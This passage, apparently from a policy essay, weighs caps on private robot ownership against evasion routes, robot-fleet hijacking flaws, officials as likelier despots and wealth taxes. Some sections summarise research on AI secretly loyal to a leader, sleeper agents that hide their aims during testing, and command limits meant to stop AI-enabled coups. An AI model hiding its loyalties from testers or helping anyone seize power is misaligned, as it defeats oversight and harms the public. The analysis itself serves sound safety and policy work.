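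If the plotter tries to make everything himself, he needs something close to an industrial economy, which is slow to build and hard to miss. If he instead buys motors, batteries and chips and has his robots assemble them, he might double his stock of robots in much less than a year, but his suppliers would have records of parts for thousands of robots. A register would catch those orders if it covered the main parts, but not if it covered only finished robots.

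Lawmakers would have to limit production as well as purchase. A cap on possession would apply to a homemade robot, but no seller would have a record of it. Builders would need to register every robot they make, including those they keep, and get a licence to build more than a few. The law would also have to count machines that can make robots, since ten of those are a much larger holding than ten robots that can only carry boxes. If such machines could ever copy themselves in a month, a limit of ten per owner would be far too high.

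The evidence on chips also favours controlling production. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) finds that new AI chips are considerably easier to track than those already distributed, because a handful of plants make virtually all the high-end ones. Controlling production would have less of an advantage for robots, which have more makers than advanced chips do, but a factory is still easier to find than the places where its customers keep their robots.

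### Taking over other people's machines

A possession limit restricts how much each person owns. If 10,000 households own one robot each and a plotter takes control of all the robots, every owner has still obeyed the law. Because the plotter never stockpiles the machines himself, he leaves no purchase records and gives the authorities almost no time to react.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several humanoid and four-legged Unitree robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an attacker complete control, and one infected robot could infect others nearby without their users' help. Makris said an attacker might end up with "an army of robots". The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped answering.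 Nine days later the company said it had completed most of the fixes.

A year later another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over the G1 from Bluetooth range. This attack could also spread between robots, but Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that he tested it on only two, in the same room, so it is unclear how far it would spread outside a laboratory. Nobody had verified which firmware versions fixed the problem when The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that Unitree had changed its cloud service in July and released new firmware in September. Laflamme praised Unitree's quick response but had not checked the new firmware.

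Unitree attracts researchers partly because its robots are cheap enough to buy and take apart, which may make its security record look worse than its competitors'. Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed one critical flaw and two high-severity ones. INCIBE's notice of the same title (2026) added three more high-severity flaws in a later version of the robot's software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that some of these would let an intruder steer the robot or shut out its real operator, and that INCIBE knew of no fix. This suggests that a plotter could also use hijacking to disable the robots that guard a building, instead of recruiting them.

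Home robots give a better idea of the possible scale. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer, was trying to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller when he found that he could reach about 6,700 DJI vacuums around the world through the company's servers. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that he told DJI, which paid him a reward and released updates, though some security concerns remained.

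It isn't clear how typical these cases are. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a hackers' group launched a database of robot flaws in 2026 and found that attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby. Only 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots had confirmed evidence of a fix. The database lists only flaws that somebody looked for and disclosed, so it can't show what share of robots is vulnerable. Some of the flaws without a confirmed fix may also have been fixed.

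There is little research on prevention. *Not an Accident* (2026), a paper on humanoid safety systems, notes that earlier studies found weak authentication in commercial humanoids' Bluetooth and Wi-Fi connections, and that researchers have paid little attention to attacks on the control and safety systems particular to humanoids. For *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), Sabouri reviewed 130 publications and compared six commercial platforms, using public documents and disclosed security flaws. He found that protections for communication links were ready for field use, while defences for robots' sensors and human operators were still largely experimental.

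A manufacturer may be able to control robots it has already sold without hacking them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of Unitree's G1 robot, found that it connected to outside servers within seconds of starting and reported its condition every five minutes. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) says the robot also receives updates and commands over this link. Many products have update channels for good reasons, and the studies don't show that Unitree has misused this one. But anyone who controls such a channel could change the behaviour of thousands of robots already sold, and a cap on buyers would not affect him.

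Hijacking robots takes skill but may cost very little. The main drawback for a despot is that his control is fragile. Owners can switch the robots off, the maker can release a fix, and machines scattered across the world can't guard one ministry. He can hardly rehearse, because a rehearsal might reveal the flaw he plans to exploit. Hijacked robots could cause chaos for an afternoon, which might be enough for a quick coup, but they would be an unreliable way to hold power for years.

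The countermeasure is better security, which possession limits don't cover. Boston Dynamics gives each of its four-legged Spot robots its own cryptographic keys, as Sabouri reports, whereas Unitree's robots have had weaknesses in credentials shared by a whole fleet. Separate keys make it harder to turn one break-in into thousands. Relying on a few large makers as chokepoints makes it easier for officials to keep watch, but it can also work against security, because a flaw in one maker's design then reaches a larger share of all the robots.

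### Going abroad, to sea or into space

Peisistratus rebuilt his forces in exile. A modern plotter could do the same by buying or building robots in a country that allows it, beyond the reach of his own state's register and police. Even if the state knows what he is doing, this weakens the premise that it can act.

Binder expects governments to have a strong economic incentive to allow robots. If one American state bans them, he writes, the build-out will move to a neighboring state. An international ban would have to hold everywhere, yet any government could get rich by leaving it, so he concludes that "someone would say yes". This argument is strong against banning a whole industry but weaker against a cap on private holdings, because a country could welcome robot factories and still forbid any one person to keep an army. Its rulers would have good reason to forbid this, since the army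 would be closer to them than to its owner's target.

The plotter needs robots to avoid depending on other people, but a foreign base makes him depend on the host government, which may change its mind, demand a share of power or betray him. He must also get the force home, past customs if he ships it in pieces or past the army if he sends it assembled. The countermeasures are import controls, an agreement among exporters on key parts and ordinary intelligence work. They fail if the host is a powerful state that wants him to succeed, but in that case his country faces something closer to an invasion than a private coup.

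A plotter who moved his factory to sea would still face legal and practical limits. A ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and a floating factory needs deliveries of parts and fuel. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A plotter would also have to launch the first machines and bring the army back down, which would make orbit one of the most conspicuous places to build it, unless robots could mine and manufacture there by themselves.

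### Obtaining an exemption

Almost any workable limit exempts somebody, such as the security firms that guard power stations and the defence contractors that build and test weapons. A plotter who runs or buys such a business can gather his force under its licence. His purchases leave plenty of traces, but they all look legitimate, so the premise that traces will warn the state in time fails.

Vermeer and colleagues would ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots with human-level AI in all civilian settings, even if the law allowed them for military use. Whoever supplies the military could then still make them. Barnett's plan for tracking AI chips has the same gap, since he expects some states to refuse to let chips in sensitive military data centres be tracked.

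An exemption takes time and money, and the firm usually has to do some real work to keep it. Its staff, customers and auditors also see much of what it does. These burdens are real, but a competent businessman is used to them, and some pay for themselves. A contractor, for example, might even get the government to buy his robots.

Lawmakers could narrow exemptions by tying each one to a contract that states the number of machines, the site and an end date. They could also require the firm to hand over finished robots promptly, and have inspectors from outside the purchasing ministry count what remains. None of this helps if the officials who grant exemptions are friends of the plotter or depend on him for their security.

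### Why a fixed cap wears out

All six routes might get easier over time even if nobody changed the law. Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later wanted to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, so his paper isn't independent support for the eight-chip limit described earlier, but it does estimate how quickly that limit would become less effective.

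As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slow rate, eight chips could do what takes 10,000 today after about six and a half years, and at the fast rate in under two. These figures ignore improvements in the chips themselves, which would shorten both times, and limits on memory, which might lengthen them. A cap on chips would have to keep falling to remain effective, and Barnett thinks the approach would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

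Hardware spreads as well. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett expects the number of chips elsewhere to grow through lawful sales and smuggling. He considers losing track of existing hardware difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He also says that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

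A cap on robots should lose its effect more slowly than a cap on chips. Better software may let one robot do the work of two, but an occupying force has to be in many places at once, and each robot can be in only one.

Barnett also thinks a government would get no clear warning before losing control, so he recommends acting early. This counts against a robot law that takes effect only after sales pass a set figure. By then, millions of unregistered robots might be in use, and their owners would resent giving any up. A legislature could delay the cap, but registration would have to begin with the first large sales.

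### Slow, costly or noticeable

Defenders of limits reply that no law stops everyone, and that a limit succeeds if it makes evasion slow, expensive or conspicuous enough for the authorities to step in. Expense is the weakest of these obstacles, because the person they fear is assumed to be rich. Delay and visibility matter more, but delay only helps if someone is watching for evasion.

By that standard, the reply works fairly well for nominees if the law rewards informers and inspectors check where the robots are. It also works for most foreign bases. It works for home production as long as doubling the number of robots takes about a year and officials can see purchases of parts, but it fails if doubling takes a month. It works for conversion only if the cap includes unarmed robots.

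A plotter could combine these routes, holding some robots in nominees' names and some under a farm licence, and building others in his own workshop. Each scheme would then be smaller and harder to detect, but he would have more ways to fail. If four schemes each had an independent 20% chance of exposure, and any one exposure ruined the plot, it would have only a 41% chance of staying secret.

The reply is weak against hijacking, which can be quick, cheap and invisible until the robots move. Defenders have to hope that security improves and that hijackers can't keep control for long. Exemptions are a harder problem for them, because noticing the machines is not enough. An official who finds 10,000 armed robots at a licensed contractor's depot will also find the paperwork that allows them, possibly signed by his own minister.

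## The case that the likeliest despots are exempt

A limit on what private persons may own would barely touch people whose power comes from their position. A minister who can exempt a contractor from the limit rarely needs an exemption himself. A head of government commands the army without buying any of it, and a general already has the weapons. The chief executive of an AI company may own no robots but can use models that nobody outside the company has seen. Critics think one of these people is far more likely to become a despot than a rich man who sets out to buy an army.

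In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most capable models. They have in mind AI that beats top human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. They accept that AI was far from this when they wrote, but note that many researchers thought it might arrive within five or ten years.

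### Three ways to do without accomplices

In their account, a leader would not need human help if he had AI that was openly or secretly loyal to him, or powerful AI that nobody else could use.

Open loyalty could arise through ordinary procurement. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Daniel Filan that current American law might allow robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief.

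Soldiers can still check a leader by refusing orders, and robots like these would remove that check. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. Designers could try to build robots that also refuse illegal orders, but generals may not trust a machine to judge whether an order is legal. A leader could also use AI to write a justification that the robots would accept.

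A secret loyalty would probably start inside an AI company. A chief executive could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then have each generation make the next secretly loyal to him, until one of them designs or runs the army's robots. The army would test the robots, but they would hide their loyalty during testing. Davidson and his co-authors note that researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents", which hide their aims until they can act on them. They concede that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that a plotter would struggle to build it into a major model unnoticed. The danger therefore depends on AI taking over most AI research. If that happened, a possession limit would not stop the plotter, because the army would own the robots and he might own none.

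Exclusive access could arise because rising costs leave fewer companies able to compete, or because a government merges the leading projects for security. Within a company, the chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best model while everyone else got a weaker one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, write that companies' internal use of their most advanced AI appears to be ungoverned, and that power could build up undetected inside those companies. They also reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, however, and found that most define "deploy" broadly enough to include internal use.

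Governments can get early access as well. Forethought reports that a recent executive order gives parts of the American government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That lead is modest today but would matter more if AI greatly sped up its own development.

Most of the ways to turn these advantages into a coup use the state's own army. A leader could give orders to openly loyal machines, call on secretly loyal ones, or hack machines already in the army's service. The other way is to use AI to design and build a new force quickly and in secret, which is closer to the danger that possession limits address. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a company whose AI replaces its entire staff and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny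 drones, which he uses against key officials.

A cap that covered manufacturers as well as buyers would apply to that man's robots. The paper says that private actors should not develop advanced AI-designed weapons without substantial government oversight, which is close to requiring a licence, so it doesn't support critics who would drop private limits altogether. But it adds that a head of state could do the same by abusing procurement to build himself a personal guard, and a private limit would not apply to him.

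### How dictatorships have begun

The historical record mostly supports the critics. In *Autocratic Seizures of Power*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) classified how dictatorships began between 1946 and 2010. They count a seizure as a coup only if members of the ousted government's own military carry it out. They call it "authoritarianization" when an elected government changes the rules so that its opponents can't compete effectively. In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) looked only at how democracies broke down, but went back to 1789. He counts a breakdown as an executive takeover when an elected incumbent undermines democracy, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections.

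| How power changed hands | Dictatorships begun, 1946–2010 (Geddes and colleagues) | Democratic breakdowns, 1789–2008 (Svolik) |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 45% | 61% |
| Takeover by elected leaders | 15% | 30% |
| Insurgency, or breakdown during a civil war | 14% | 7% |
| Popular uprising | 5% | 2% |
| Foreign imposition | 16% | no such category |
| Rule change by an existing autocratic elite | 5% | no such category |

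Soldiers and incumbents therefore account for 65% of the dictatorships and 82 of Svolik's 90 breakdowns. Insurgency is the closest match for a private army, but it resembles one only loosely. According to Geddes and colleagues, political parties led most insurgencies, many rebels were fighting colonial rulers, and insurgencies rarely succeeded against a democracy.

The threat has since shifted from generals towards elected leaders. In *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of the book, the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse points out that its data end just as democratic erosion began to speed up. In a later article, *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik attributes four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s to executive takeovers. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2023) also conclude, in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen*, that most new autocracies this century arise when elected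 leaders dismantle democracy from within. They blame parties that exist mainly to advance one leader's career.

A takeover in Svolik's sense can take years, whereas Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* counts an executive coup only when a leader suspends the constitution in one stroke. Her finding that Niger was the only democracy to suffer such a coup between 2000 and 2013 therefore need not contradict Svolik. A leader who spends a decade packing courts and harassing newspapers may never need armed robots, so neither a cap on private owners nor one on commanders would stop him.

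Age protects democracies better against military coups than against takeovers by their own leaders. Svolik estimates that once a democracy has survived for about two decades, its yearly risk of a military coup drops from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. Over 20 years, the higher rate implies about a 46% chance of a coup and the lower rate about 10%. He found no such decline in the risk of an executive takeover. Leaders who take over from within may also be harder to remove. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses a newer data set covering 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders installed by coups have significantly shorter tenures than those who extend their power while in office.

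All of these plotters needed other people, so the record is a limited guide to a robotic age. Geddes and her co-authors write that individuals lack the resources to overthrow a government and that "Only groups can do it". Cheap, obedient robots would make that false. The data include no one-man conquests because nobody could attempt one.

The record also comes largely from states that already tried to stop private citizens from raising armies. Private despots may be rare partly because those efforts worked, and if so, their rarity is no reason to relax them. But automation might make officials more dangerous too. Davidson and his co-authors think mature democracies rarely suffer coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The drop to 1 in 200 might not last if machines replaced those soldiers. So officials probably remain the greater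 danger as long as the state has far more force than anyone else, but the margin could shrink if private robot factories outgrew the army's.

### The enforcer objection

To close every way around a cap, officials would need to know where each robot was, who controlled each company and what people were building on their own property. A state that can find every hidden robot can also find dissidents, and the people it governed would have few robots of their own. According to the enforcer objection, a state strong enough to police all possession already has the means of despotism. Aristotle wanted the king's guard to be weaker than the people, and strict limits on private robots could upset that balance by weakening the people.

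Cheap AI labour makes this more serious. Davidson and his co-authors note that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With AI to do the work, a leader could expand surveillance and enforce laws selectively against his opponents. A cap would help him do this, because if thousands of firms were a robot or two over the limit at any time, he could choose which ones to prosecute.

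In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Punishing people afterwards would be useless there, because a few killers could destroy city after city. To illustrate what full prevention might require, he described a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones always running. AI would sort through the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers.

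Bostrom stopped short of recommending this. He didn't claim to know that such an easily made weapon could be discovered, and he warned that a system capable of "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way. He suggested that several independent parties should have to agree before such a system could operate, and that each official should see only the information he needed.

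Defenders of possession limits can reply that enforcing them would require nothing like a freedom tag. A would-be despot needs thousands of machines, whereas Bostrom's killer, like the terrorist, needs only one device, and the state can start with the factories that make the machines. To use invented figures, stationing five resident inspectors at each of 100 factories would take 500 people. Visiting each of 100 million households once a year would take 100,000 inspectors if each made 1,000 visits. Random checks to expose nominee buyers would also need far fewer people than that. If ten million people and firms owned registered robots, checking 1% of these owners each year would take another 100 inspectors at the same rate.

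This reply is convincing as long as robots are made in factories. If small workshops could double their stock of robots every month, officials would have to watch the workshops too, and enforcing the law would require something closer to the surveillance that Bostrom described. Factory inspection also gives the government close knowledge of a few sites that a plotter in office would want to control. He would find it harder to use the inspectors for his own ends if they answered to the legislature or a court instead of to him.

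### Limits on what officials may command

Lawmakers could also apply a quantity cap to officials, limiting what they command instead of what they own. Forethought's report recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or several senior officials would have to approve them, possibly with judges able to veto them.

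Suppose 10,000 armed robots are enough to take a capital and each commander may direct at most 500. A plotter would need 20 commanders, including himself if he were one. Unlike a nominee buyer, a commander ordered to surround parliament would know he was being asked to help seize power.

It is hard to decide how much force is too much. Davidson told Filan that 10% of an automated army might be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a plotter tries to convince them he has already won.

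The report also recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers to guard against secret loyalties. But if four developers each supplied a quarter of the force, each would control far more than Davidson's figure of 10%. Using several suppliers protects the state only if they can catch each other's hidden loyalties, or if the rest of the machines would resist instead of standing by.

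In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. Forethought later called for more work on firmer rules, including a ceiling on the autonomous force that any one person can command and a requirement that several people authorise its use. It also suggested geofencing, software that stops a weapon from working outside a set area.

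Other proposals would help Congress and the courts see what the government does with AI. Agencies would have to keep comprehensive logs as federal records, and software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to congressional committees or to a body like the court that oversees secret surveillance. National security whistleblowers would be free to talk to Congress. AI companies are badly placed to do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

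Forethought sees the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year as a chance to enact safeguards. It accepts that some rules could slow the adoption of AI and that a democracy also has to survive its foreign rivals, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

A leader on his way to seizing power would try to remove these checks. Davidson and his co-authors reply that he couldn't change some of them alone, such as the terms on which a company supplies its AI. That gives little protection if he can threaten the company or switch to another. They argue more persuasively that many leaders are opportunists who would seize power only if an easy chance came up. A written limit on command also gives a reluctant general a legal reason to refuse, and an attempt to repeal it would clearly warn the leader's opponents.

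### Useless, insufficient or harmful

Limits on private buyers can still help even though officials are exempt. A chief executive with his own robot factories could build a force outside the army, and he would have more reason to try if checks on the army's machines worked. But if a country capped private robots and left one person in command of an automated army, it would be guarding only against the less likely kind of despot.

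Whether the limits would also do harm depends mostly on how the state enforces them. Inspecting factories and very large holdings gives a ruler few new powers, but searching homes for forbidden robots gives him many. A cap is also safer than a ban, because a million owners with ten robots each would still have ten million between them. However, those owners would struggle to act together, and a government that controlled the makers' update channels might be able to switch the machines off.

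The order of the laws also matters. If lawmakers disarm a ruler's private rivals before they limit his command, he will have less to fear from refusing those limits.

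## The case for limiting fortunes or spreading power instead

A cap on robots leaves a rich person free to spend money on mercenaries, bribes or any weapon that lawmakers did not list. Some critics of possession limits would therefore limit the fortune itself. Others would spread wealth or force so widely that no one person could overpower the rest. Both groups have to explain why a large fortune is dangerous, and many economists doubt that owning wealth, as opposed to spending it, does much harm.

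In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. They think only a steep worldwide tax on capital could then stop inequality from growing without limit. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, the economist Tom Holden replied that we should care about inequality in what people consume rather than in what they own. Holden argued that if production needs only capital, taking capital away hurts investment, so the government should tax consumption instead.

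Many others agree with Holden. Econlib, an economics website, says that many public finance theorists would measure inequality by consumption. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the largest fortunes are mainly business assets, which provide jobs. That defence is weaker if a business runs on robots, because it then has fewer employees who might refuse to help its owner take over a country.

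The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2016) uses an example to show why taxing only consumption can seem fair. Under a 30% consumption tax, two people who each spend $100,000 in a year both owe $30,000, even if one of them also has $100 million in savings. The saver has only postponed the rest of his tax. He would owe another $30 million if he spent all his savings now, and because his untaxed savings earn interest, the tax has the same present value whether he pays it next year or in a century.

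The treasury can afford to wait, but people who fear a private army can't. Suppose the saver puts his $100 million into a factory that makes robots. He goes on spending $100,000 a year, and the factory keeps its robots to build and staff more factories. A consumption tax treats all of this as investment. The Money Illusion's *If you are actually concerned about inequality*, a blog post in favour of progressive consumption taxes, says that investments should be "fully expensed", so that owners can deduct their whole cost. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, would at first tax the services of robots only when they go to final users, since taxing the robots themselves would discourage investment. The owner could therefore pay $30,000 a year while commanding thousands of machines. (Korinek and Lockwood say that they are concerned only with raising revenue, so they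 weren't trying to solve this problem.)

A government could try to close the gap by taxing a private army as a luxury, like a yacht. Zvi points out that some investment is really consumption. But the tax office would have to decide which robots were workers and which were soldiers. Because some robots could do both jobs, this would be as hard as enforcing a cap.

Zvi isn't bothered by inequality as such. He would happily become a thousand times richer and stop ageing even if other people owned galaxies. But he takes seriously the concern that "sufficient wealth soon becomes power". He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up news media to promote their views, and who now says that all three have happened. A cap on robots wouldn't prevent any of these, because none of them requires robots.

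It is harder to say how large a fortune must be before it threatens a government, and economic models don't help much. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Patel in June 2026 that he and Trammell had not included political economy in any of their models.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think that the growth of fortunes used to limit itself. Workers can use only so many tools, so as the rich built up capital, each new piece earned less and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit. Rich people would still save more than others and earn higher returns, partly because small investors can't buy into many private firms.

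A tax meant to keep anyone from becoming dangerously rich would have to be far steeper than one meant to raise money. Suppose, using invented figures, that the largest fortune grows by 20% a year and everyone else's wealth by 15%. The fortune would double relative to theirs in about 16 years. A yearly tax of about 4% on it would hold the ratio steady, which might be enough for someone worried only about growing inequality. But it would do little about a man who could already afford an army, especially if robots kept getting cheaper. Korinek and Lockwood expect that a tax on capital may eventually be needed if AI systems come to absorb most resources. In their simple model, the best rate is about 4%, the rate at which people discount the future. Under a 4% tax, a stock of robots that would otherwise double every year would still grow by 92% a year.

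Trammell and Patel concede that even their own tax would be costly, and more so than it would be today. In an economy that grows by accumulating machines, anything that discourages saving also slows growth. The evidence from today's economies is mixed. The Cato Institute cites a study of 20 rich countries between 1980 and 1999 that found wealth taxes lowered growth only modestly. It also cites a Tax Foundation simulation in which a tax of 1% on wealth above $1.3 million and 2% above $6.5 million eventually left the United States with 13% less capital.

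Capital could also move abroad to avoid the tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and he puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that he would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade at a 5% return, but after a year at a 100% return. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, and the country that attracted the most of them might grow too powerful for the others to punish. So the tax needs an international agreement, which would be harder to reach than today's agreements on tax havens. Factories that moved abroad would also be out of reach of inspectors at home.

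Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Savers would rather spend their money than accept less than some minimum return, say 5% a year. If the government takes half of all income from capital, a machine has to earn 10% before tax to leave savers with 5%. People therefore build fewer machines, until the machines are scarce enough to earn 10%. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital, but they could still save less. Albrecht adds that capital grows explosively when machines are easy to copy and move, and shrinks quickly under a tax for the same reason.

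His argument works better against a tax on all capital than against a tax on only the largest fortunes. If the tax began at $1 billion, people with less could build the machines and still get their 5%. The economy would lose whatever advantages very large investors have, and Trammell and Patel think those are considerable. Someone who fears a coup might accept that loss, as people accept the cost of an army.

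Zvi thinks a wealth tax could work across the whole planet if the strongest powers wanted one. His main objection is that voters probably wouldn't be among those powers once they had neither economic nor military value. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander expects voters to become keener on taxing fortunes when growth no longer depends on capitalists and "immortal unemployed plutocrats" lord it over everyone. Until then he sees little use in campaigning, because powerful politicians already campaign for wealth taxes and lose. If both men are right, the tax will become popular at about the time that voters lose the power to impose it.

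Trammell and Patel also suggest two gentler measures, but neither is well suited to stopping a despot. Taxing large inheritances would discourage saving less than taxing the living would, since about half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. But the tax would be due only after the would-be despot had died, and Zvi doubts that the very rich would die in such a future. They also propose making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. Zvi expects this to cause enormous waste and asks what would count as spending. If guards and weapons counted, the law would push a would-be despot to buy them.

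### A ceiling on what one person may own

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns wants an upper limit on personal wealth. In *Limitarianism* (2024) she proposes that a country with good public services, such as the Netherlands, should aim for nobody to have more than about €10 million. She would pursue this through measures such as taxes, inheritance rules and limits on pay, rather than a single confiscatory law. Her reasons include that surplus money could meet urgent needs and that great wealth undermines political equality. In an earlier essay, *Having Too Much* (2017), she describes how the rich can fund campaigns, decide which candidates get a hearing, shape public opinion and threaten to move their businesses. She argues that rules on campaign spending can't stop all of this, because much of it happens outside formal politics.

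A $10 million ceiling on wealth would make a robot army much harder to buy. At the G1 robot's current price, at least 14 people with $10 million each would have to pool everything they had to buy 10,000 robots, though fewer people would be needed as robots got cheaper.

A ceiling on ownership also doesn't limit control. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, though he owns only a small fraction of its shares. Someone with $10 million and shares that carry extra votes could still run a company that made a million robots. Robeyns's limit would need a second rule on voting rights or on how easily shareholders can dismiss a chief executive.

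OpenAI once capped its investors' profits at up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, because it would have kept investors from becoming "technofeudalist barons". OpenAI has since dropped the cap, so a limit that a company sets for itself may not last until it matters. The cap also limited only investors' profits, so it would not have stopped the company's own managers from misusing its models.

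### Giving everyone machines of their own

Instead of reducing the largest fortunes, a government could make everyone else harder to dominate. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce it. The last column below lists how a despot might respond to each.

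| Scheme | What citizens get | How a despot could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | Stop the gifts |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Stop the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets that the state owns | Take over the government, which votes the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Income-producing assets of their own, perhaps with votes | Confiscate the assets or ignore the votes |
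| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that they can direct, shut down or even destroy | Disable the switches or frighten people out of using them |

A basic income might even help a despot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that if people came to live on payments from the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them. They compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Trammell and Ho think such fears may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports elderly and disabled people whose labour it doesn't need. But the elderly can vote, and they have working relatives who expect to grow old. A ruler who no longer needed either votes or workers would have less reason to keep paying.

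A sovereign wealth fund could outvote a chief executive who was building an army, which millions of small shareholders might never organise themselves to do. But it would also give whoever runs the government a say in every large company, including those that make robots. Heads of government are more likely than businessmen to become despots, so the risk might outweigh the benefit unless someone independent of them cast the fund's votes. Universal basic capital avoids this risk by giving the shares to citizens directly. Korinek and Lockwood also favour it as a precaution before AI displaces much labour, because it gives people a stake without discouraging investment.

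Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches might sound cartoonish, but offer them to show how far the idea of control could go. They compare using one to going on strike. In March 1920 a rebel brigade occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. Workers went on strike, civil servants refused to cooperate, and Kapp gave up within five days. Robots running the railways and power stations would have kept working for him. If ordinary citizens owned those robots and could turn them off, they could halt the work as the strikers did.

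The switches wouldn't stop a plotter's robot army, because he would be very unlikely to fit them to his own robots. They would deprive him of electricity, spare parts and a working economy to tax. That would hurt a despot who wanted to rule for years more than one who had his own generators and needed only a few hours to capture a ministry.

A plotter could defeat the switches by cutting off communications if each machine ran until its owner sent a signal to stop. If machines instead needed their owners' regular permission to keep running, cutting communications would shut them down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a switch of this kind for AI chips in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), as an emergency measure to slow dangerous AI. Large-scale AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies all signed off every week. Each signature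 would cover every device or none, so nobody could use the system to turn off only his enemies' machines. Citizens' switches couldn't have that protection, because they are meant to let each owner act alone. They would also be a nuisance, since machines would stop whenever an owner forgot to renew permission.

People might also not dare to use their switches. Shutting down your machine costs you your income, and a regime that knows who owns what can send a robot to your door. If only a few people do it, they suffer and the regime survives, so each person has reason to wait for the others. Strikers face the same problem, but they can see their colleagues walk out. Hackers or a foreign enemy might also find a way to trigger millions of switches at once, which is why Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks in adding them to critical infrastructure. Hospitals and water pumps would probably need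 an exemption, so a plotter would want to draw his power from a hospital's supply.

### An armed people

Trammell and Ho also argue that spreading capital widely might protect even people who own none. They compare this to the American founders' case for gun ownership, which held that when many people are armed, even those without guns are safer from an oppressive government.

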